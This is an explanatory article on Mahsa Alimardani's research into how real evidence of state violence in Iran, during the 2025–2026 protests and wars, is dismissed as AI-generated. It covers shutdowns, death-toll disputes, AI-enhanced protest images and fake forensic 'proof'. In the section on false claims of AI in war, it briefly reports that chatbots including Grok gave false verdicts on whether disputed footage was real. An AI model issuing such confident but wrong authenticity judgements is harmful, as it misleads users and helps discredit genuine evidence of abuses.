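# Mahsa Alimardani on the liar's dividend: how real evidence of abuses is dismissed as AI

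## Mahsa Alimardani, Iran's control of information and the liar's dividend

Mahsa Alimardani researches how governments control information, with Iran as her main case. Her best-known argument is that governments can dismiss real photographs and videos of state violence as AI because people know that AI can produce convincing fakes. Some people will believe the government, and others will stop trusting the evidence. Most of her evidence comes from Iran in 2025 and 2026, a period that included two wars, a nationwide uprising and the killing of thousands of people during an internet blackout.

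Alimardani has worked on digital rights in Iran since 2012, according to the American radio programme On the Media, which interviewed her for *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses* in early 2026. She is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and associate director of the Technology Threats and Opportunities programme at WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses and defends the credibility of their footage. Her WITNESS staff page, *Mahsa Alimardani, Associate Director*, lists a fellowship on information controls supported by the Open Technology Fund and earlier work at ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, where she led research and advocacy on censorship and surveillance in the Middle East and North Africa. She is a campaigner as well as a researcher, and some of her claims below are interpretations that a more detached observer might put less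 strongly.

### The liar's dividend

Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2018). It is the benefit a wrongdoer gains when people doubt real evidence because they know convincing fakes exist. Most of the harms Chesney and Citron surveyed arise instead when people believe in events that never happened.

Chesney and Citron described two ways for a liar to use deepfakes to deny the truth. The liar can produce a doctored recording that seems to contradict the accusation, but somebody may expose it. Or the liar can denounce the genuine recording as a deepfake. Chesney and Citron called this second tactic, which takes almost no effort, the liar's dividend. The dividend grows, they wrote, "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". This is awkward for anyone who warns the public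 about synthetic media, including WITNESS.

They expected authoritarian governments to benefit. If people lose faith in what they see and hear, and truth becomes a matter of opinion, power goes to whoever can make an opinion most prominent. They also expected ordinary bias to contribute, since people would have a respectable reason to reject evidence they would rather not believe. In 2018 these were forecasts, based on research on bias and on how the phrase "fake news" had been used.

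Alimardani told On the Media that it is enough for people to be "aware or worried about AI" for someone who wants to deny the truth to cast doubt on it. Nobody has to produce a deepfake, or even point to one. She added that the tactic existed before AI, which has only made it much easier, so examples of denial from before 2018 don't count against her claim. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot, founder of the digital human rights organisation the De|Center, explain how AI has also made the tactic available to more people. In their account, the surest way to cast doubt on a war crime used to be to control the networks and seize the footage, which took a state. Now anyone with a social media account can do some of the same work.

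In a February 2021 opinion piece for WIRED, *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'*, Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, had warned about authoritarian use of the tactic. The piece opens with a video from Myanmar in which a young woman leading an exercise class at a roundabout in the capital accidentally films a coup. Behind her, a military convoy drives up to make arrests at the parliament. The video was real, but amateur sleuths spent days debating, in the terms of image forensics, whether she had used a green screen. They doubted the video because they were curious and trying to be careful, and a government that wants to discredit a video can exploit the same habit.

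### Generated images and enhanced images

An AI-generated image is produced by a model rather than recorded by a camera, an easily missed difference that matters in several of the Iranian cases. In January 2026, the AFP journalist Anuj Chopra reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated videos of the Iranian protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. One showed women smashing a vehicle belonging to the Basij, a state militia.

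An AI-enhanced image starts as an authentic photograph of a real event, which somebody then sharpens or retouches with an AI tool. The tool fills in detail that the camera never captured, and it makes mistakes. In one protest picture from December 2025, it merged two members of the security forces into a single figure. A sceptic who searches such a picture for traces of AI will find them, but is wrong to conclude from them that the event never happened.

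Alimardani worries that the public no longer sees the difference between real photographs enhanced with AI and wholly generated pictures. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026), she wrote about women in Iranian prisons who face the death penalty. People who said they were defending these women circulated real photographs that AI tools had enhanced until they looked manufactured, often alongside wholly generated pictures. In her view, this made the prisoners' cases harder to defend.

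A generated image can depict something that really took place. *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran*, an essay in The Atlantic, gives the example of Turkey in 2025, where AI-generated images of real protest moments made it harder to tell what had happened. Whether AI made or altered a file is therefore a separate question from whether the event occurred. Detection means examining a finished file for signs of AI. Verification means establishing what footage shows, and where and when it was filmed, by any means available, such as matching the location or finding other witnesses and other cameras.

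### Why Iran is fertile ground

Verification needs witnesses, cameras and a way to contact people at the scene, and Iran's government has spent decades making all of these scarce.

The Iranian government also has a long record of concealment. In 1988 it killed between 2,800 and 5,000 political prisoners. Alimardani's family left Iran around that time, and she told On the Media that she grew up, mostly abroad, hearing about the mass graves. She contrasted this with the experience of a prison survivor's son, who grew up inside Iran and learned what had happened only after he left. After enough concealment, people disbelieve the government even when it tells the truth. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the war of June 2025 some Iranians assumed the authorities were exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths from Israeli and American strikes, until they saw the damage themselves.

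Independent journalism in Iran is weak, so much of the footage reaches the world through volunteers. One important channel is Vahid Online, an anonymous X account apparently run by one person, who admits to being unable to check everything. Human rights groups and fact-checkers such as BBC Verify then try to confirm the material. The people who film also have good reason to stay anonymous, since guards at checkpoints have searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Authentic footage therefore often has no named author and little record of where it has been, which would also be true of a fake.

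Iran's government also controls information by shutting down the internet. In 2009 millions of people protested against an election result they considered fraudulent, and a video of the death of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, spread around the world. Alimardani describes it as one of the first times that protest footage went viral. The government imposed its first significant internet restrictions during those protests, but they were brief and the video got out. By November 2019 it could impose a near-total national shutdown, which it did for almost a week during protests over fuel prices, and security forces killed perhaps 1,500 people. That figure comes from a Reuters investigation and remains in dispute because the shutdown kept anyone from establishing the true number.

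Internet shutdowns in Iran do not affect everyone equally. In *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Alimardani describes "white SIMs", phone lines that give selected people unfiltered internet access. The system has existed in some form since at least 2013, and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, the state body for internet policy, formally instituted it in July 2025. It became a scandal four months later, when a new X feature that displays an account's location exposed pro-government figures who were posting from inside Iran without the tools other Iranians need to get around the filters. Alimardani writes that some white SIM users had long passed for opposition voices.

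Alimardani sees the surveillance, shutdowns, propaganda and privileged access as layers of a single system meant to simulate the popular support that the government has lost. Outsiders can't easily tell how far anyone planned it as one system, but officials have spoken openly about privileged access. On 10 March 2026 the government spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said, "For those who can carry our voice further, opportunities will be provided." Five days later a CBS News interviewer asked the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, why he was online when millions of Iranians were not. He answered that he was "the voice of Iranians".

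A shutdown adds to the liar's dividend because an official can tell the world that a video is fake while the person who filmed it has no way to reply.

### From the war of June 2025 to the war of 2026

The events behind Alimardani's recent writing took place within about nine months. War between Israel and Iran began on 13 June 2025 and lasted twelve days. By 18 June the Iranian authorities had imposed a near-total internet blackout on most of the country, as Alimardani and Gregory recount in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

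On 28 December 2025 protests broke out over the collapse of the currency, and they soon turned into demands for an end to the political system. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group that documents abuses and deaths in Iran, later counted protests at 682 locations in 203 cities and all 31 provinces. On 8 January 2026 the government cut the internet, phone networks and landlines. The worst of the killing came that day and the next. The blackout lasted nearly three weeks, the longest the country had seen, and almost all the footage that got out went by satellite. Alimardani told On the Media that the head of one large internet provider lost his job for disconnecting his network two hours later than the others.

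On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Further internet shutdowns followed, and by 10 March Iranians had spent a third of the year so far almost entirely offline. Less than three weeks after the first strikes, Alimardani and her WITNESS colleague shirin anlen, who writes her name in lower case, suggested in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026) that people may remember this war as the first in which AI overwhelmed the information environment on such a scale.

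### How many people died in January 2026

The highest death toll reported for the crackdown is roughly ten times the lowest, partly because the counting methods differ. Iran Human Rights (IHRNGO), a group based in Norway, counts only deaths it has verified directly or through two independent sources, as it explained in *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran*. HRANA also aims for a verifiable minimum. The highest figures are estimates by people inside the health system. Two senior health ministry officials gave one to Time magazine, which Israel National News relayed in *Protests in Iran*, and WITNESS (2026) cites similar reports from medical workers. The government issued its own total, which IHRNGO disputed in *Iran Protests Death Toll*.

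| Source | Date | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, disputed by IHRNGO | January 2026 | 3,117 | Official total |
| IHRNGO | January 2026 | at least 3,428 | Protesters only, in 15 provinces |
| HRANA, cited by WITNESS | 29 January 2026 | 6,479 | Deaths verified firsthand |
| HRANA's fifty-day report | 23 February 2026 | 7,007 | All verified deaths, with 11,744 more cases under review |
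| Health ministry officials, via Israel National News | January 2026 | more than 30,000 | 8 and 9 January alone |

The February count is the most detailed. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* (2026), about 1,350 pages long, divides the 7,007 deaths into 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 civilians who were not protesting and 207 members of military and government forces. It includes the names of 4,555 of the dead, according to *A Name-Based Reckoning* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. NIAC also notes that the government published a list of names this time, which it had not done after earlier protests.

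Over the past five years, the authorities have announced, on average, only 12% of the executions that IHRNGO recorded, which the group gives as a reason to distrust the official total. This is good evidence that the authorities habitually under-report, but a poor basis for calculating how many people died in the streets, because executions and shootings go through different channels.

The figure of 30,000 is harder to assess. IHRNGO's sources in the health ministry put the dead, including security forces, at around 3,500 for the five days from 8 to 12 January. The officials who spoke to Time gave more than eight times that number for the first two of those days. Both sets of sources are anonymous and work for the same ministry, and nothing in the public record explains the difference between their figures. Alimardani wrote in March of an estimated toll of "up to 20,000 or even 30,000".

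The government has used the disagreement to dismiss all the figures. As Alimardani summarised its argument for On the Media, HRANA's verified deaths and open cases together fall short of 30,000, so all the figures are lies. The February numbers do add up to only 18,751, but that total would be a maximum only if HRANA knew of every death, and the group accepts that it may never have access to all of them. Alimardani knows of families so frightened by the process of retrieving a body that they refuse to talk to anyone or to have their child's name on a document. Because of these missing cases, the toll could be well above HRANA's, though they don't prove that it reached 30,000.

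The most authoritative findings so far came in September 2026 from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. Its mandate had expanded in January to cover the new protests, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission urgently calls on Iran to immediately halt executions* (2026). The mission concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that many of the violations amounted to crimes against humanity. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News summary carried by Global Issues, gives no overall death toll but reports that at least 221 children were killed, some as young as two. HRANA had counted 236.

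## How real protest footage from Iran was made to look fake

In the days after the killings of 8 and 9 January, contacts inside Iran sent Alimardani photographs of blood on the pavements of Shiraz, a city in the south. The photographs show only the ground because, as Alimardani explained in her April essay on the women prisoners, the photographers could not risk being seen holding a phone. A woman in Tehran told her about cleaning crews washing blood off the streets of her neighbourhood. The woman had no pictures to send because there were too many security forces around, and phone searches at checkpoints made it dangerous to carry any.

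Nothing suggests that the Shiraz photographs are fake, but they would be very hard to verify. They show a patch of pavement, with no walls, signs or rooflines to match with other images of the place. An image generator could also produce something similar in seconds.

Alimardani and Rigot argue that this kind of scarcity makes real evidence easier to deny. When few real pictures are available, a single flawed one gets a lot of attention. It might be a fake, or an authentic photograph that somebody has edited with AI. Sometimes the picture has no flaw, and somebody has planted the accusation. Officials or their supporters then use the charge against one picture to dismiss the whole record of the protests. Fact-checkers often settle the matter, but only after the initial disbelief has spread. In Alimardani and Rigot's account, a lie can work even if it is later disproved, because it only has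 to create "an interval of doubt".

### The "Tank Man" video

Alimardani's best-known example is a video from the first days of the protests. A protester in black sat down in the middle of Jomhouri Street in Tehran, in front of security forces on motorbikes, and refused to move. Alimardani dates the scene to 28 December 2025, and The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) reports that the video was posted the next day. Many viewers compared the scene to the man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025) reported that the protester was later beaten.

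Alimardani told On the Media that the person filming was high up in a building and had zoomed in, so the video was blurry. A screenshot of it went viral. At some point somebody else edited the screenshot with a generative AI tool, which merged two of the security officers into one. Israel's official Persian-language account then shared the edited picture, and the story became that the whole thing was an Israeli conspiracy. Alimardani considers this very dangerous, because the authorities force jailed protesters to confess that they work for Israel.

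Whoever edited the screenshot probably just wanted a clearer picture, and nobody in this chain had to intend deception. But the edited picture had a visible AI error, and it appeared on the account of a government that Iran's leaders blame for the protests.

The independent evidence about the Israeli account concerns a different picture. *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026), by the fact-checking site Misbar, examined an image that the Israeli foreign ministry's Persian account had posted, in which Iranian police hose two protesters at close range. In the image, one protester is missing a foot and the writing on the police vests is gibberish. Misbar traced it to a genuine video from the city of Hamadan, which a BBC Persian journalist had posted on 31 December. In the video the protesters stand in front of a water cannon, but nobody sprays them directly.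 This edit went further than the one Alimardani describes, since it changed what the police were doing. The ministry did post an altered protest picture that week, which makes her account more plausible but doesn't confirm that the ministry shared the Tank Man picture too.

Masoud Payahu, who filmed the Tank Man video, is serving ten years in prison, and the fate of the protester he filmed is unknown. His lawyer says Payahu worked in a building overlooking the street, filmed the scene without thinking and posted it only to a private Instagram story, from which somebody else took it. A revolutionary court convicted him under a law on espionage and cooperation with Israel, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence, according to HRANA's *2026 Protests*. In a video he released on 1 June 2026, quoted in RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*, Payahu said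 he would go to prison the next day and had never denied filming the scene. He also said he had no part in the editing, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported.

A court that imprisons a man for filming a scene has accepted that the scene took place. The charge also sustained the government's allegation that the video served an Israeli plot, a claim that doesn't depend on the video being fake. The AI edit made the footage easier to dismiss, but the government could have accused the man of working for Israel without it.

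### Two pictures of one morgue

After the January killings, an AI-generated picture of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue spread widely. According to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026), pro-government accounts then used it to claim that an authentic photograph of a young woman mourning at the same morgue, at Kahrizak, was also made with AI.

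France 24's journalists proved them wrong by working out where the woman had stood. A brown and beige wall appears in her photograph and in two videos from the morgue that the journalists had already verified. A satellite image from the company Vantor shows the same wall and a white building visible behind her. She was in front of the entrance to a large building with a red roof. Other footage from the courtyard, shot from different angles, shows many bodies on the ground.

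The European Broadcasting Union's verification team used similar methods on other clips from Kahrizak. EBU Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* describes how the team matched the brickwork and a blue sheet under the bodies to an earlier video, and identified the logo on some body bags as that of Tehran's main cemetery. The team could not verify the sound, which included crying and singing. Vahid Online, which had posted the clips, had noted that the audio might have been altered.

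A nonsensical shop sign can be enough to expose a fake at a glance. Confirming that the photograph of the woman was real took a satellite image and two other videos from the same courtyard, and those videos existed only because several people had risked filming there. The Shiraz photographs have no such videos to support them. Verification is therefore slowest, and most likely to fail, where the security forces have done most to stop people filming.

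Iranian state television did not deny that there were bodies. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a broadcast in which a reporter visited a state forensic facility in southern Tehran to explain the numbers on the body bags. State television also interviewed the head of the forensic service, who suggested that Iran International, a Persian-language channel based in London, had used those numbers to reach its figure of 12,000 dead. The channel says it got the figure from sources inside the government.

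While state television was arguing about how to count the bodies, the government's supporters online were calling a picture from the morgue fake. This looks more improvised than scripted. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) found the same inconsistency among defenders of the government abroad, some of them not Iranian. They called videos fake, old or AI-generated, but they also described the crackdown as a necessary security operation, which concedes much of what they were denying.

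### Fakes made by the government's opponents

Some of the material most useful to the government came from its opponents. During the 2026 war, Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary correctly called the video a fabrication in a formal statement, but according to Alimardani it also used the video to dismiss reports of mistreatment of political prisoners in general as enemy psychological operations. Iran International quietly removed the video. In this case the broader dismissal came from an official body rather than anonymous supporters, though Alimardani is the only source for it.

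On 9 April Eyal Yakoby, a 23-year-old American pro-Israel activist with a large following, posted a picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, presenting it as a scene from the January massacres. Within hours Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify identified it as AI-generated, pointing to meaningless Persian shop signs and anatomical errors in the bodies. Yakoby deleted it. In *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*, Full Fact also concluded that an image users had shared thousands of times was AI-generated.

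The AI-generated picture resembled a real event. Three months earlier, the woman in Tehran had watched crews wash away blood but had been too afraid to take out her phone. Alimardani and Rigot write that the government now had the discredited fake it needed to support its argument that all documentation of the massacres was suspect. They name no official who used it that way, so the case shows only that the government had the opportunity.

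Alimardani gives one example of doubt spreading from fakes to real footage. Two days before he posted the fake, Yakoby had reposted authentic footage of Iranian casualties. One reply complained that "Central Casting", AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything". This is a single anonymous comment, and its author blamed other things besides AI. It illustrates the reaction she worries about but doesn't show how common it is.

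People also make fakes out of sympathy. The German broadcaster DW checked a video, viewed more than 750,000 times, of an enormous night march lit by mobile phones. A user who had posted it said she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her.

### The disputed chants

Real footage can come under suspicion even when nobody has edited it. Some protesters chanted for Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. On 30 December an account claiming to represent the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group, alleged that somebody had dubbed pro-monarchy chants over a protest video, and it posted what it said was the original. Pro-government accounts quickly spread the claim.

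Alimardani looked into it and told On the Media that this account had also been the first to post the supposedly dubbed version. "They created the manipulation, and they created the accusation," she said. She thinks government operatives posing as the MEK ran the account to make genuine chants for Pahlavi look fake.

The order of posting is suggestive but is not proof. An earlier copy might have circulated in a private channel, or its owner might have deleted it. Genuine MEK supporters, who are rivals of the monarchists, would also have wanted to discredit the chants.

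Other evidence shows that the Iranian state runs this kind of deception. *The web of Big Lies*, by Akbarzadeh, Naeni and colleagues, describes state-sponsored disinformation campaigns after the 2022 protests that aimed to discredit influential dissidents and stop an effective opposition from forming. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes Iran's use of inauthentic social media accounts during the war. OpenAI has said that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent journalists, and Langmoen investigates one of them in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. This evidence makes Alimardani's explanation believable, but it doesn't identify who ran the account in December.

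A commentary in International Policy Digest offers a rival theory. It claims that somebody is manipulating protests and footage to exaggerate support for the monarchy, and that this also helps the government by splitting the opposition and leaving supporters of a democratic republic without a voice. If the government can gain both from faked chants and from the charge that real chants are fake, we can't determine who made the video by working out who benefits.

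### The eight women in Donald Trump's post

On the morning of 21 April 2026, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, Donald Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release them. He included a screenshot of a post in which Yakoby claimed that Iran was about to hang the women. The White House account repeated the message, and the State Department's Persian-language Instagram account translated it.

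The women were real, and so were the original photographs. Somebody had enhanced the portraits, probably with AI, giving them stylised black backgrounds and unnaturally smooth skin. The claim of eight imminent executions was wrong. Alimardani set out what human rights groups knew about each woman by 24 April:

| Woman | What happened | Situation by 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Trial with her husband and two neighbours, on a charge of acting for the US government and hostile groups | Death sentence |
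| Mahboubeh Shabani, 33 | Arrest in Mashhad, accused of carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle | In prison on a capital charge, no verdict |
| Diana Taherabadi, 15 when arrested | Seizure from her home in Karaj | In the juvenile section of a prison, awaiting a verdict |
| Ghazal Ghalandari, 16 | Seizure in a raid in Yasuj | Held at an undisclosed location |
| Venus Hossein-Nejad, 28 | Arrest at her workplace in Kerman, then a forced confession on television | Free on bail |
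| Golnaz Naraghi, 37 | Arrest in Tehran, where she worked as an emergency doctor | Free on bail |
| Panah Movahedi, 24 | Disappearance in Tehran on 9 January | No news of her whereabouts |
| Ensieh Nejati | Arrest in Darab on 10 January | No further news |

Alimardani's article says in one place that six of the eight women are verifiably real, and in another that all eight are documented political prisoners. The details support eight. The evidence is thinnest for Movahedi and Nejati, but IHRNGO confirmed both cases and sent a summary of Movahedi's to a fact-checking site on 22 April. The figure of six may be an earlier count left in the text.

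By the end of the day Iran's judiciary had called Trump's post "fake news", saying that some of the women were already free and the others faced at most imprisonment. Hossein-Nejad and Naraghi had been freed, but the claim about the others was false. A court had sentenced Hemmati to death days before, and Shabani's charge, *moharebeh* or "enmity against God", can carry the death penalty. Because Trump's post exaggerated, the judiciary could deny something that was not happening and use that denial to conceal a real death sentence.

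A day later Trump announced that Iran had cancelled the executions at his request, and that four of the women would be freed immediately while the other four would serve a month in prison. Alimardani found no human rights group, court filing or reporter to support those numbers. Within hours the Iranian embassy in South Africa posted a grid of images of eight women in hijab, generated with AI and labelled as such. In the caption, the embassy said Iran would execute these eight girls the next day, invited readers to ask Trump for help and thanked ChatGPT.

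The joke depended on people confusing enhanced portraits with generated ones. The judiciary could have denied the claim about the executions even if the photographs had been untouched, because the claim was wrong. The enhancement added a second reason for doubt, and people were soon arguing about whether Taherabadi's photograph was AI-generated while she was in a juvenile prison. Alimardani argues that all this made the women's cases harder to defend. That is plausible, but she does not identify any woman whose treatment changed because of it, and international attention sometimes protects prisoners.

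### Intent and advantage

In January 2026 Alimardani argued in The Atlantic that the Iranian government gains more from this doubt than anyone else. Whether the government deliberately creates the doubt is a separate question, and the evidence that it does varies a good deal from case to case.

The Iranian state's intention to keep footage scarce is hard to dispute, since it imposed the shutdowns, searched phones at checkpoints and sentenced Payahu to ten years. There is also good evidence that official bodies exploit errors once they appear. The judiciary did so with the collage and, according to Alimardani, with the Iran International video, and the embassy posted its parody from an official account.

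State media can cast doubt on real evidence without AI. In July 2026, social media users reported that a woman had died in Isfahan during unrest after two executions, but she appeared alive within hours. *Old playbook, new 'victim'* (2026), from Press TV, the state's English-language broadcaster, presented the mistake as confirmation of a coordinated, foreign-backed campaign to stir unrest. Its headline implied that earlier reports of deaths had come from the same playbook.

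The evidence that the state produces the flawed material is much weaker. Nobody has identified who edited the Tank Man screenshot. Yakoby and the woman who made the night march had their own reasons, and only in the MEK case, if Alimardani is right about it, did government operatives plant the doubt themselves. ISD's *Axis of amplification* (2026) describes how state media, Iran's proxies and Western supporters blamed the United States and Israel for the protests. People who already believe this can dismiss real footage as fake without instructions from Tehran.

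The government arguably benefits from doubt about footage because it has more ways to answer an accusation. In March anlen and Alimardani pointed out that the Iranian state uses its own media to document civilians killed by foreign strikes, while nobody had comparable means to document the protesters killed in January. DW's fact-checkers also found that footage of pro-government rallies was easy to verify but protest footage was hard. If viewers stop trusting any pictures from Iran, the government still has its television channels, courts and official death toll, while a family with one blurry video has no other evidence to show.

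Others have also gained. Alimardani and Rigot think that Yakoby posted his fake to strengthen the case for war, and the chants, if they were fake, helped one part of the opposition against another. Nobody has measured these gains against the government's, so the claim that it gains "more than anyone else" remains a judgement. The claim is most convincing for the killing of protesters, where a lack of trusted evidence leaves the official account unrefuted. It is less convincing when foreign bombs kill Iranians, because the government then needs people to believe the pictures.

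## How false claims of AI spread in war, and how far they persuade

Within days of the start of the 2026 war, people were calling the Iranian government's own pictures fake. On 28 February, the first day, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a port city in the south. The Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On 3 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, according to Alimardani and Rigot, although later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found an X user who had dismissed a second photograph of the same burial site without mentioning AI, claiming in a "fact-check" that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic.

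The people who doubted the graves were opponents of the Iranian government, and many had good reason to distrust it. But the United States and Israel, which denied killing civilians, stood to gain from the accusation. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the charge of fakery has "no fixed political target". ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) records that social media accounts also falsely claimed during the war that a press conference by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was a deepfake.

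Chatbots have made such mistakes more common. According to anlen and Alimardani, chatbots including Grok, which is built into X, produced false verdicts on disputed footage during the war of June 2025.

### Ambient uncertainty

Alimardani and Rigot borrow anlen's term "ambient uncertainty" for doubt about all images, regardless of the evidence for any one of them. This doubt can put people in physical danger. In June 2025, Israel sent evacuation notices to residents of Tehran, some with vague or inaccurate descriptions of the area and some in the middle of the night during a blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and fake official messages circulated at the same time, and people struggled to tell which warnings were real.

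Doubt about what is real can also harm people when nobody is trying to hide a crime. In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, posted a photograph in which the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" appeared on his blanket. The person behind a pseudonymous account with more than 20,000 followers on the social network Bluesky took the misspellings as a sign of AI and suspected a scam. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a local market, but people kept calling him an AI creation. For Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, a reporter checked his identity card and spoke to him on a video call, where he walked around the room and showed the view from his window.

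Garbled writing is reasonable to notice and had exposed fakes before, but it is also common on cheap textiles, where English serves as decoration. The same accuser had once suspected a photograph of a mother in Gaza because of the nonsense text on her sandals, then found the sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022, before AI image generators were widely available. The eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that trying to judge whether a video was fake changed where viewers looked, whether or not it was real.

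Ismail's accuser was worried about sending money to a fraudster. Bluesky told Gizmodo that it had found individuals running hundreds of accounts to exploit sympathy for people in crises. The accuser later deleted his claim because he couldn't prove it. "Liar's dividend" is a poor name for this case because there was no liar who stood to benefit.

Other cases from Gaza look more deliberate. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at al-Shifa Hospital, and the altered image circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Critics of Israel made false claims of AI too. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering as they waited for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation backed by Israel and the United States. Many people called it AI, but the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign of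 that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the video real footage used as propaganda.

### Fake forensic proof

Some people who claim that images are AI-generated now offer technical-looking evidence. On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for a news outlet affiliated with the Iranian state. The Guardian and The Telegraph published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images".

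A real forensic heatmap uses colour to mark the parts of an image that look irregular. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed these heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani, said they marked no meaningful flaws. He also said that detectors of AI-generated images usually assess the whole picture, while maps of local flaws are used more to detect older kinds of editing, such as Photoshop work. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Their colour legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense.

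Kouchari answered by posting flat, naturally lit originals beside the heavily processed versions he had released. Both showed the same three people in the same positions. He wrote that he didn't expect even the raw files to convince his accusers, and he later deleted the post.

Better evidence already existed in pictures of the same scene that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken seconds later from another position. An image generator can easily produce one convincing picture of a bombed square, but it is much harder to produce two sets that show the same place consistently from different angles. Both men worked for the same agency, so Vakili's pictures are less independent than a stranger's would be. They are strong evidence against AI generation but weaker evidence against staging, which the heatmaps were not used to allege.

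The second case involved a real forensic method. On 9 March, The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a crowd in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed the picture was a fabrication and offered an error level analysis as evidence. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

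Error level analysis relies on how the JPEG format compresses pictures. Each time software saves a JPEG, it divides the picture into small blocks and discards some fine detail. The first save discards the most, and further saves at the same quality discard less and less. An analyst saves the file once more at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one and brightens the difference. An object pasted into the photograph late in its history has gone through fewer saves than its surroundings and may stand out. Sharp edges and busy textures stand out too, even in an unedited picture.

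The institute had run this analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons and text. A screenshot records the colours on a display and compresses them all again, which removes most of the differences the method looks for. The patterns that remain come largely from Instagram's processing, the screenshot itself and the edges of thousands of people and flags, so they couldn't prove the photograph either fake or real. Even with the original file, the method might miss a wholly generated picture, because it is designed to find edited parts of a photograph and a generated picture may have the same compression history throughout.

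The account also posted a "normal map", a tool from 3D graphics that turns the light and dark areas of a flat photograph into coloured patterns. The journalist Craig Silverman, who discovered the screenshot error, calls this kind of technical-looking image analysis, which proves nothing, "forensic cosplay". The newspaper defended the photograph on 11 March, in a statement reported in TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. By then, anlen and Alimardani write, many Iranians in the diaspora believed the picture was AI. They cite no survey to support this, and the number of views does not show how many people believed the thread, because it includes people who laughed at it.

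In March 2026, it was reasonable to ask whether an agency photograph was real. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) admitted in *Fact check* that AI-generated images from an agency called SalamPix had fooled several news organisations, including their own, DW.

### The interval of doubt

The New York Times took two days to answer. Alimardani and Rigot think that kind of "interval of doubt" is enough for a lie to work. A worked example with invented numbers shows what a careful viewer should believe during the interval.

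Suppose 200 clips of a war are circulating, 100 real and 100 fake. With no other information, a viewer should give any clip a 50% chance of being real. If accusers call 30 of the real clips and 30 of the fakes AI, a clip they accuse still has a 50% chance of being real. Suppose investigators can also find a second camera angle for 80 of the real clips but only 4 of the fakes. Of the 84 clips with a second angle, 80 are real, so finding one raises the chance that a clip is real to about 95%.

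A fake heatmap makes the accuser look able to tell real clips from fakes. If the viewer thinks that accusers target 60 of the 100 fakes and only 20 of the real clips, an accusation should lower the viewer's estimate of the chance that a clip is real to 25%. That reasoning is sound, but the viewer is wrong to trust this accuser.

A viewer's starting estimate of how likely a clip is to be real can also be wrong. Ismail's accuser told Gizmodo that people who see equal amounts of real and synthetic material come to expect the same split everywhere, and that he might have done so himself. If only one clip in ten were fake, a viewer should start out 90% confident that a clip is real, and an accusation that is equally likely whether the clip is real or fake should not change that estimate.

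The example also shows why the photographs of blood in Shiraz are so easy to doubt. If people can film freely, only 20 of the 116 clips with no second angle are real, or about 17%. But if fear of the police means that only 10 of the real clips have a second angle, 90 of the 186 clips without one are real, or about 48%. The lack of a second angle is then almost useless for judging whether a clip is real. A viewer who judges footage from Iran as if people there could film freely will reject a lot of real footage.

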